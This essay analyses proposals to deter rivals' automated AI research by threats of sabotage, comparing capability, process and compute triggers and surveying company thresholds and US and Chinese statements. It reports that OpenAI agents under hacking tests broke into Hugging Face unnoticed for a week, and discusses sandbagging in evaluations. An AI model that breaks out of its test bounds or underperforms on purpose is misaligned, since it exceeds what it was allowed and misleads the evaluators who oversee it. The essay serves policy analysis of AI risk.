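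Some evidence supports these strategists. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a strategy game in which teams play the governments and companies in an AI race. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by acting against the other. In this simple version, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

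But Root also finds that the model becomes less stable when he adds the possibility of preemptive strikes. This is closer to the RAND critics' point, because a doctrine that makes such strikes normal gives states more reason to expect them. A declared threat can also create pressure to act that the race alone does not. Once a government has announced that it will respond to a recursion with sabotage, waiting another month for better evidence may look like weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that fear of a rival's breakthrough would exist without MAIM, but MAIM could still add to the danger.

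Researchers also disagree about whether a longer race would be calmer. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because it leads competitors to neglect safety. He also warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's argument complicates the case for more warning time, since each extra month lets analysts check their evidence but also gives them another chance to raise a false alarm.

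Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could lead a state to attack preventively, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. In the RAND podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), he and David Frelinger say that seeing AI as a winner-takes-all race makes such misunderstandings more likely. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND built to study when competitors would turn to preventive attacks and how their beliefs about the timeline affect the risks they take.

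Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He would also have both countries invest in intelligence, keep up with each other's AI and make their societies more resilient. They would hide, disperse and harden their data centers so that an attack would achieve little.

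His plan would lower the reward for attacking early, but it conflicts with what MAIM requires. Delaney says that someone who favors MAIM might want AI companies *not* to pursue the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what is going on. A country that hides its data centers is less exposed to a mistaken attack, but its rival will also take longer to discover a real recursion and have fewer ways to stop it.

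## Why not make a model's capability the trigger?

A threat is hard to enforce if it depends on who chooses the experiments inside a foreign data center. A capability trigger looks simpler because once a company sells access to a model, a rival government can often get hold of it and run whatever tests it likes. The government could then announce that it will respond to any model that scores above a certain threshold.

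Many tests give results too late, which is the usual objection to a capability trigger. This is much less true of tests for the one skill that a recursion requires.

### Why test results come late

Companies use their models before outsiders test them. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* noted that the American and British AI safety institutes assessed models only before external release. They had no way to track the models that companies were using for their own research. Some outsiders have since seen more, notably METR during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but only with the company's permission.

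GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, gives an idea of the delay. By early August 2026, Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level on its scale of hacking ability. The company had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests, and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It released Astra on September 3, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

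So at least 27 days passed between Astra's internal use and the safety evaluation that came with its release. The delay was longer than that, since somebody had already used Astra on the mathematical problems. A month matters little at the old pace of progress, but a project moving ten times as fast would make about nine months of progress, measured at the old pace, in 27 days.

An evaluation published at release also can't cover a model that a company never releases. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that one of the models involved was unreleased, and that OpenAI has not named it and has since deactivated it. OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later.

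These delays are a weaker argument for a process trigger than they seem, because a recursion would also happen inside a company. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, or how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments. A spy who could learn who approves the experiments could probably also steal the test scores. With either trigger, a government needs to know what companies do with models they haven't released.

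Even a timely test can underestimate a model. Developers can improve a finished model with more training or with scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a mistake. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis points out that developers can't fully predict how much this will add. Suppose a government sets its trigger at 80 points on a test of research skill, and a rival's model scores 70 in January. In March its developer gives it better tools and it scores 85, but a government relying on the January result would still think it was below the trigger.

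A model might also do worse in a test than in real work, which OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls "sandbagging". Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI has said it is getting harder to determine how capable its models are, because a model may outperform people in some areas while remaining difficult to evaluate in others.

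Tests also go out of date. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test can't distinguish Astra from a successor that is ten times better. OpenAI also suspected that the model might have been trained on some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. A company can replace a test in a few weeks, but governments that have tied a threat to a particular score would have to tell their rivals about the replacement, and the rivals might reasonably suspect that the threshold had changed.

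Finally, a score measures how capable a project's model is, but premise 3 of the deterrence argument is about how fast the project is advancing. Two projects might both score 60 even though one has gained 2 points since the last test and the other has gained 12. Repeated tests would reveal the difference, but it takes time to be sure that a faster pace will last. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. If "several" means three, a project would make as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 rate before it met the threshold.

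### The same model in different quantities

Even a perfectly timed and accurate test would not measure how many copies of the model are doing research. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, and each copy of its model does as much research as one of them. According to the growth equation, with λ at 0.6, adding 20 copies would speed up the company's research by about 6%. Adding 20,000 would make it about 16 times as fast, provided the company had enough chips for the extra experiments. The model's score would be the same in both cases, so a rival with a capability trigger would have to threaten sabotage in both or in neither.

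A capability trigger would also catch ordinary commercial products. AI research is largely programming, and Abecassis observes that a model built to be the best at programming is likely to be better at AI development too, whether or not its makers intended this. A company that only wanted to sell a coding assistant to banks could therefore set off the trigger. The same problem arises with hacking. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for hacking, and says it is also the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. Threatening to sabotage any project with such a model would mean threatening much of the AI industry. Rivals might not believe the threat, and companies could comply only by giving up their best products.

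Fist and colleagues draw a similar distinction for domestic policy. They want government intervention to target only the development activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. If automated research passed a danger threshold, they would have the government give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or to spreading existing AI. A company could comply without withdrawing anything from sale. They aren't sure that slowing AI research would be worthwhile. They are writing about regulation by a company's own government, but a foreign threat is also easier to obey if it leaves the company something profitable to do.

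### The skill comes before the recursion

The strongest reply to these arguments is that a capability trigger can give earlier warning than a process trigger. A company can't hand its research over to AI until it has a model that can do the research, so a test can detect that ability before the recursion starts.

The claim that capability lags applies to the abilities a recursion produces, such as being able to defeat any network's defenses. A government that waits for such an ability may find that the recursion is already over. A test of AI research skill comes near the start of the process. OpenAI's framework follows the same order, with "a superhuman research-scientist agent" as the leading indicator of fully automated research and a faster pace as the lagging one.

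How much extra warning a capability trigger would give a government depends on how quickly the company puts its new model to work on research. If the company spent four months checking the model's judgment, moving chips from customers and reorganizing its staff, rivals would get four more months, almost as long as the 134-day response in the earlier example. But a company that already used thousands of copies of an older model as research assistants might replace them with the new one over a weekend. The trigger could then give almost no extra warning, especially if outsiders hadn't tested the model yet.

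Abecassis thinks that waiting for the recursion is about as late as anyone could react. He considers an earlier trigger, the capabilities that make a recursion possible, but finds serious problems with that too. Frontier models improve at many skills at once, developers can't predict how good the next model will be even in a narrow field, and a model's abilities continue to grow after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting what spies hear the developers say.

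Abecassis sets three conditions for a red line. The other side must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the state making the threat must be able to monitor it, and it must be possible to explain it clearly. Research skill meets the first condition, since a recursion is impossible without it, but it is hard to monitor and hard to explain clearly. Abecassis therefore wants to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Governments can monitor factories and large buildings far more easily than skills. He accepts that such limits would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

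### Stopping at the chips

Abecassis and his colleagues at MIRI later worked this out in detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit AI training by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that a training run requires:

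- The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the coalition would monitor them.
- Smaller runs would need no approval.

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The agreement's ban would be strict enough that nobody could train either model again, though people could keep using existing models.

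To prevent secret training, the coalition would forbid keeping more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for training, 16 chips would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days but take almost five years to reach the level at which training is banned. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rules fairly quickly but would be of little use for building a frontier model.

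The coalition would also have to find the chips that companies already own, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. To check what the chips were doing, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to them.

Limits on training runs would gradually become less effective, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP in four years would produce a model about as capable as a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP does today. A single invention could also bring years of this progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold.

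For this reason, the agreement would also prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Like MAIM, this ban limits a process, but it is stricter because it would cover research by people as well as by AI systems.

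The means of enforcement resemble MAIM's escalation ladder. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a state that tried to build superintelligence, and its members could then disrupt the project in other ways. The main difference is that the coalition would act earlier, while the state was still gathering chips or starting a forbidden training run. Under MAIM, the state might already be running automated researchers by the time its rivals acted.

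Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that can do much of AI research. Such a model is dangerous as soon as a company runs enough copies of it, so inspectors would have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. That would require much more intrusive monitoring.

By late 2026, this had become a serious difficulty for the proposal. METR thinks the pace of progress at Anthropic has probably doubled, mostly because of AI. The agreement would leave existing models in use, so inspectors might already need to check whether companies were using them for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues warned that their plan would work less well the longer governments waited.

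Governments could also break the agreement quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force a cheating state to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but Scher and colleagues prefer to keep today's AI available and rely on inspection. They also concede that, as of mid-2025, neither superpower was worried enough to agree to a halt. If states won't sign a treaty, MAIM has a considerable advantage because it can start without one.

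Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could use inspections to add earlier red lines, and could keep discussing which developments would prompt which response. A government might ask for notice of a very large training run, demand an inspection when a model became good enough to do AI research, and reserve sabotage for a recursion.

Graded responses of this kind would make an early trigger less dangerous, because a mistake about a training run would lead to awkward talks rather than an attack. But the scheme needs inspectors, and states may not have admitted any. Without them, the earliest signs a rival can observe are chip shipments and data center construction. Proponents who want a wide safety margin before inspections begin would therefore watch much the same things as MIRI, but plan a milder response.

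### Danger without a recursion

A rival may also have reason to fear a model that had no part in automating research. Hendrycks and colleagues list a cyberweapon among their examples of superweapons, and it would be just as destructive if humans had chosen every experiment that led to it.

States already take an interest in this ability. Homeland Security News Wire's June 2026 commentary, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, repeats a report that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The writer only presumes that the targets were China and Iran. But an official in Beijing who believed this report would worry about what the models could do now, whether people or AI systems were designing their successors.

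Astra is the best test case so far. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, the company designated it the first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks that exploit them.
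- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI reported these results itself, but a company that wants to sell a model has little reason to exaggerate the danger of releasing it.

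The case for treating recursion as *the* act to deter has a gap, because a trigger set at recursion would not have applied to Astra. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. A rival that had announced only that trigger would have had no declared response to a model that might help break into its power grid or military networks.

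A capability trigger would have applied, but it is hard to see what the rival should have demanded. OpenAI responded to its own finding with safeguards. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. These measures are meant to stop customers from misusing the model and the model from acting on its own. A rival state would worry more about a version without the safeguards, which OpenAI has and the American government might obtain. The rival could feel safe from that version only if OpenAI deleted the model.

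It would also have been hard to tell when a model had crossed the line. After the July attack on Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether an OpenAI model had already reached Critical. One told Fortune (2026) that the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives deep control over an operating system. Peter Wildeford, by then at the AI Policy Network, replied that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. These experts had a published definition and an attack that OpenAI had admitted, and a foreign government would usually have less information than that.

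States can also respond to a rival's hacking skill with milder measures than sabotage. A model that finds flaws can help a system's owners fix them, and a state with a slightly weaker model can still use it for defense. Governments have not generally tried to stop each other from employing talented hackers. They threaten to retaliate for destructive cyberattacks, as the American generals whom Hendrycks and Khoja mention have done. They could extend that threat to attacks by AI and reserve sabotage for cases where waiting for an attack would be too late.

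That approach works only while the rival could still respond after the first attack. If a model could disable the systems that control nuclear weapons, a state could not safely wait to be attacked, and it would have as much reason to act as it would against a recursion. Nothing OpenAI published about Astra shows such an ability. But under a deterrence policy with no capability trigger, a state would have to ignore the threat from such a model until the model was used as a weapon.

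### What the companies' own thresholds measure

AI companies have faced a similar choice in their safety policies and have not settled on one kind of trigger. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is capable of "fully automated AI R&D".

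OpenAI defines the Critical level by a skill or a result, although it sounds like a process trigger. The model must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. OpenAI could therefore reach the Critical level while people still chose all the experiments, if their AI assistants made them fast enough. It could also run a recursion without reaching that level, if the AI researchers were only competent and progress was only three times as fast. A government that used this threshold as its trigger would sometimes respond to the wrong project.

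OpenAI refers to the process more directly in the September post that Business Today quotes, saying that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. It says the decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. Hendrycks and Khoja draw a similar line, though OpenAI would presumably want to judge for itself what counts as safe.

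Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a phrase Ball quotes in *Iron Makes Iron* from the company's investor filing. In the filing, Anthropic warned that it might meet this definition "imminently". The threshold depends on how fast progress is and what causes it, not on what any one model can do or whether people are in charge. Anthropic therefore has to work out how much of an acceleration came from AI. METR could only guess at this after weeks inside the company.

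*Bare Minimum Mitigations* quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, which describes the danger as the misuse of "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". The policy names a capability but defines it by its effect on the pace of progress. The worry is that somebody could use such models to obtain or spread other powerful AI unsafely.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* distinguishes the share of the work that AI does from AI's ability more clearly than the companies do. A company crosses one of the paper's thresholds when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. AI agents cross the other when they could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. The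 paper presents both thresholds as aids to communication, not as triggers for action, and acknowledges that AI agents may never cross the second.

A rival government would be unwise to borrow any of these thresholds, because the companies that write them can also change them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Companies also interpret their own rules. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, when it restarted the run under new security requirements. Four days later, it announced that Astra was at the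 Critical level. That may have been a sensible way to apply the rule, but a rival government might have expected a longer halt.

OpenAI has since given more weight to how it uses a model. On November 18 it published separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and it can stop the output of models doing research work within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards deal with some of the danger before release, but outsiders can't use them to find out how much of the research the models are doing.

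Outsiders have also tested research skill less than other dangerous abilities. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk without outside evaluators in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5. Several organizations, including the American and British institutes, had tested the model's hacking ability. The critique also criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. The strongest reply to the process trigger depends on detecting research skill before a recursion begins, so governments convinced by that reply should want much better tests of that skill.

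### Comparing the triggers

Research skill and hacking skill need separate rows in a comparison because they signal different dangers. The compute row uses the limits in MIRI's proposed agreement.

| Trigger | How early is it? | How closely is it linked to the harm? | How likely is it to catch acceptable work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI research skill | Before a recursion, by days or months, if tests detect the skill promptly | Loosely, because the danger depends on how many copies do research | Very likely, because good coding products have much the same skill |
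| Capability: hacking skill | Before a cyberattack, but possibly after a recursion | Closely for cyberattacks, loosely for a decisive lead in AI | Likely, because defenders use the same skill to find and fix flaws |
| Process: AI research without people | When the recursion begins, after much of the speedup may have happened | Closely, if removing people is what makes research accelerate | Unlikely, because companies can still sell their models and use them as assistants |
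| Compute: large training runs and stocks of chips | Possibly years before a recursion, unless existing models can already start one | Loosely, because many large runs are harmless and better algorithms weaken the limit | Very likely, because it stops most new frontier models, including useful ones |

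## Do governments see automated research as the destabilizing act?

No government seems to have publicly named a rival's automated research as grounds for sabotage or force. Chinese officials and Communist Party writers now warn that AI may be speeding up its own development, but they worry mostly about people losing control of AI. In September 2026, President Trump described AI as a race to be won, then in November he agreed with China on "joint guardrails" that neither side has spelled out.

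A state has little reason to fear a response to automating AI research unless it thinks its rival will see this as a threat. Suppose American officials put the chance that Beijing would see automated AI research as a threat at 30%, the chance that it would then order sabotage at 50%, and the chance that the sabotage would work at 50%. They would put the chance of losing the project to sabotage at 7.5%. If they raised the first estimate to 90%, that chance would triple to 22.5%, even though China's hackers were no better.

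### Would leaders see the danger?

Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all doubt that governments see automated research as the destabilizing act. In Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, they object that powerful states may lack the strategic foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival that is racing ahead. Their doubt is reasonable, because an official has to accept a long chain of argument before seeing a military threat in AI choosing the experiments instead of people.

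Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, and need little excuse to do so. They add that many analysts in the American national security establishment know the argument about automated research, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are equally aware of it. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts a podcast about China, gives them some support in *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, a November 2026 interview. He says American hawks who talk about "winning" the AI race typically mean building AI that can improve itself, and that Chinese analysts understand why the hawks want to build it first.

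Analysts don't order sabotage, and an agency can spy on AI companies for years without treating any discovery as an emergency. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, implied in September that American agencies were spying on Beijing. That makes spying on AI companies fairly likely, but it doesn't show whether anyone is looking for automated AI research.

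The Institute for Progress (IFP) seems to think American agencies are not yet well organized for this. It wants them to set up a joint organization to target Chinese regulators, AI executives, lead researchers and company networks. Analysts there would warn senior leaders when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk. IFP may not know what the agencies already do in secret, but its advice suggests that a general mandate to spy is not enough.

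Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change once national security experts understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But the comparison is less encouraging than they intend, because governments had about two decades after 1945 to work out nuclear deterrence, and they had seen what the bomb did to two cities. For a threat against automated AI research to work, governments would have to accept the danger before anyone had demonstrated it.

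### What Chinese institutions have published

The most direct official reference to self-improvement is in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released on September 14, 2026. In the preface, the committee writes that models and algorithms are already learning, optimizing and recursively improving themselves. It calls this a "self-accelerating trend", in the English version that Mint quotes, and urges vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

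This is close to premise 1, that AI research feeds on its own output, and it is good evidence that someone in the Chinese state has noticed the trend. But the committee does not connect the trend with a rival's lead. It proposes laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and its first priority is still promoting AI innovation.

TC260 blames certain foreign states for one of the risks on its list, accusing them of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips, software and tools. The hostile act it describes is withholding the means to do AI research, not automating that research.

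Accounts of the framework's status differ. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) presented the previous version as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understood the risks. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government". According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release, the committee wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator.

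The framework has some practical weight. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean analysis, explains that such frameworks feed into national standards, then industry rules, and then company practice. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also cited it the day after its release, when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). I think it is best read as official guidance on how China should manage AI risks, rather than as a position on what China would do about an American data center.

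Two months later, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, used stronger language. On November 16 it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The Chinese term is less precise than the English one, and some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

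Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that others may read the article as the journal's own view and not as a change in policy, and notes that it does not call for slowing down. Both readings are consistent with the article. A Party journal would probably not publish such a warning if the leadership found the idea ridiculous, but it can publish one long before any ministry has to act on it.

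Articles on the journal's website earlier in the year took other positions. In June, Qiushi's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) carried an essay by Yang Jianlei, who described AI as a new production tool without independent consciousness. He warned that misconceptions about AI, including panic about machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgment.

In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Zhong (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. Zhong's answer was to govern AI faster, and never to refuse to develop it. Zhong also urged countries to oppose stretching national security to cover AI, and to oppose any country putting its own security above that of others. Many in Beijing would presumably describe an American threat to sabotage a Chinese data center in those terms.

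China's leaders have continued to focus on control of AI. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June and said in July that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. Chinese officials have also rejected calls to slow AI development. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that they see a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

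China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might seriously endanger the computer networks that China's essential services depend on, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. His ministry runs much of China's foreign intelligence work, so his view of the threat matters more here than a standards committee's. He was worried about what the models could do, which would suggest that capability is the trigger, and he called for stronger security at home in response.

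Beijing also has a practical reason not to call automated research a hostile act, because Chinese companies want to do it too. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, regards recursive self-improvement as a critical path to artificial general intelligence, though he warns that it would create new risks for human oversight. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "also feel the risks" that worry Americans, Mint reports.

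### What Washington has said and done

In mid-September, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News. Taken literally, the slogan is a blunt version of premise 3, that a lead can become decisive. But he concluded that the United States should win, and he didn't connect winning with any particular way of doing research. A Chinese official who already feared American dominance could reasonably find the slogan more alarming than any technical report on automation.

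Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Mint reports that the summit produced a new channel for reporting AI incidents, but doubts that it will achieve much. Governments would use such a channel only after something had gone wrong. They might also not answer it, as when Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on an existing crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis. A government that wanted to deter a recursion would need to explain its trigger beforehand, so the broader AI dialogue between the two countries is a more promising place to do it.

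Trump's tone had changed by November 20, the day after he met Xi at a summit in Shenzhen. He said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs.

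A rule about military decisions would limit how armed forces use AI, but it would not stop a company from automating its research. The guardrails could eventually cover research as well. For now, foreign governments will find it hard to judge what Washington would tolerate, because the president went from "sick conspiracy" to "joint guardrails" in about two months.

Export policy gives some evidence of what the administration believes. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the critics' case against these exports depended on superintelligence being close. A government that feared China would soon automate AI research would have had little reason to let it buy the chips to do so. But the administration might also have allowed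 the sales to help Nvidia or to discourage China from building its own chips, and the Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting chips. The Brookings article also assumed that AI progress had leveled off, and METR's study of Anthropic now makes that hard to believe.

Some members of Congress have singled out automated research. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report internal models shown to be able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. It is still a bill, and it would apply to American companies. The reporting threshold depends on what a model can do, so a company might have to file a report before it had automated any research.

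In November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might lose control. Common Dreams reports that he asked the AI industry to change course, and it mentions no threat against other states.

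### RAND's advice to keep options open

RAND published a strategy paper for the US government in 2026, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*). The paper recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now so that the government can choose among several strategies later. RAND thinks too little is known about the path to superintelligence to commit to one strategy.

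One of the seven strategies it considers, called Deterrence, would have the United States stop its own frontier development above certain thresholds and use every tool of national power to prevent foreign programs and, "if necessary, destroy" them. This is harsher than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because the United States would set out to suppress foreign programs while giving up its own race. As Clark describes it, the strategy depends on thresholds for AI development in general, and automated research has no special role.

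MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about whether one actor could gain a decisive advantage, whether governments can agree on restraint, and whether technology controls could suppress a rival's program. RAND lists these questions among its main uncertainties. If suppression is not feasible, a state can press ahead while others hold back, and threats against it achieve nothing.

A government that followed this advice would acquire much of what it needs to enforce a process trigger. It would learn to monitor AI systems and computing at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements, and write emergency plans. But it would probably not announce a trigger yet, because a public threat would limit its later choices. Waiting seems sensible for a government unsure whether recursion is dangerous, but its rival would have no warning in the meantime.

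RAND advises the government but does not set its policy. Clark thinks current American strategy mostly resembles another option on the list, Acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety as a byproduct. He is not neutral, since his company's leaders have called for a slower pace, but Trump's statements in September fit Clark's description.

### Scientists and employees who do single out automated research

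The clearest statements that automated research is a special danger come from people who don't speak for any state. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in 2024, scientists drew a red line against AI improving AI without human approval and help. That line concerns human oversight, so a company in the United States or China could respect it while using AI to move much faster than its rivals, which is the outcome deterrence strategists fear.

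In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, about 1,300 AI industry employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask for threats against anyone who refused.

The letter gives little justification for its claims, so IFP examined them in the report by Fist, Khan and colleagues. IFP found empirical evidence that companies are moving quickly toward full automation, but considered the timing uncertain. The claims that automation would pose serious risks and that pacing is a good response depend more on qualitative arguments. IFP could not rule out either claim, and it thought the risks were serious enough to prepare for.

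IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines in advance that set thresholds for unacceptable risk and specify how much human oversight automated research needs. It explicitly does not argue that such research already justifies intervention. The guidelines would start to answer how much approval is enough, which the scientists' red line left open.

IFP also recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. In such talks, the two governments could agree on what counts as automated research before either accused the other of it. But IFP also wants tighter chip controls to lengthen the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage to manage the risks. TC260 lists such export controls among the dangers to AI safety, so the measures meant to make pacing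 possible might lead Beijing to reject it.

Hendrycks and Khoja would say that proposals like these still need to be backed by a threat. They argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless somebody can detect and stop violations, and they see MAIM as a way to make that possible. The scientists and employees may eventually have to decide how to enforce the limits they want. So far they have asked governments to prepare for an agreement, and no government has treated their concern about automated research as a reason to threaten another state.
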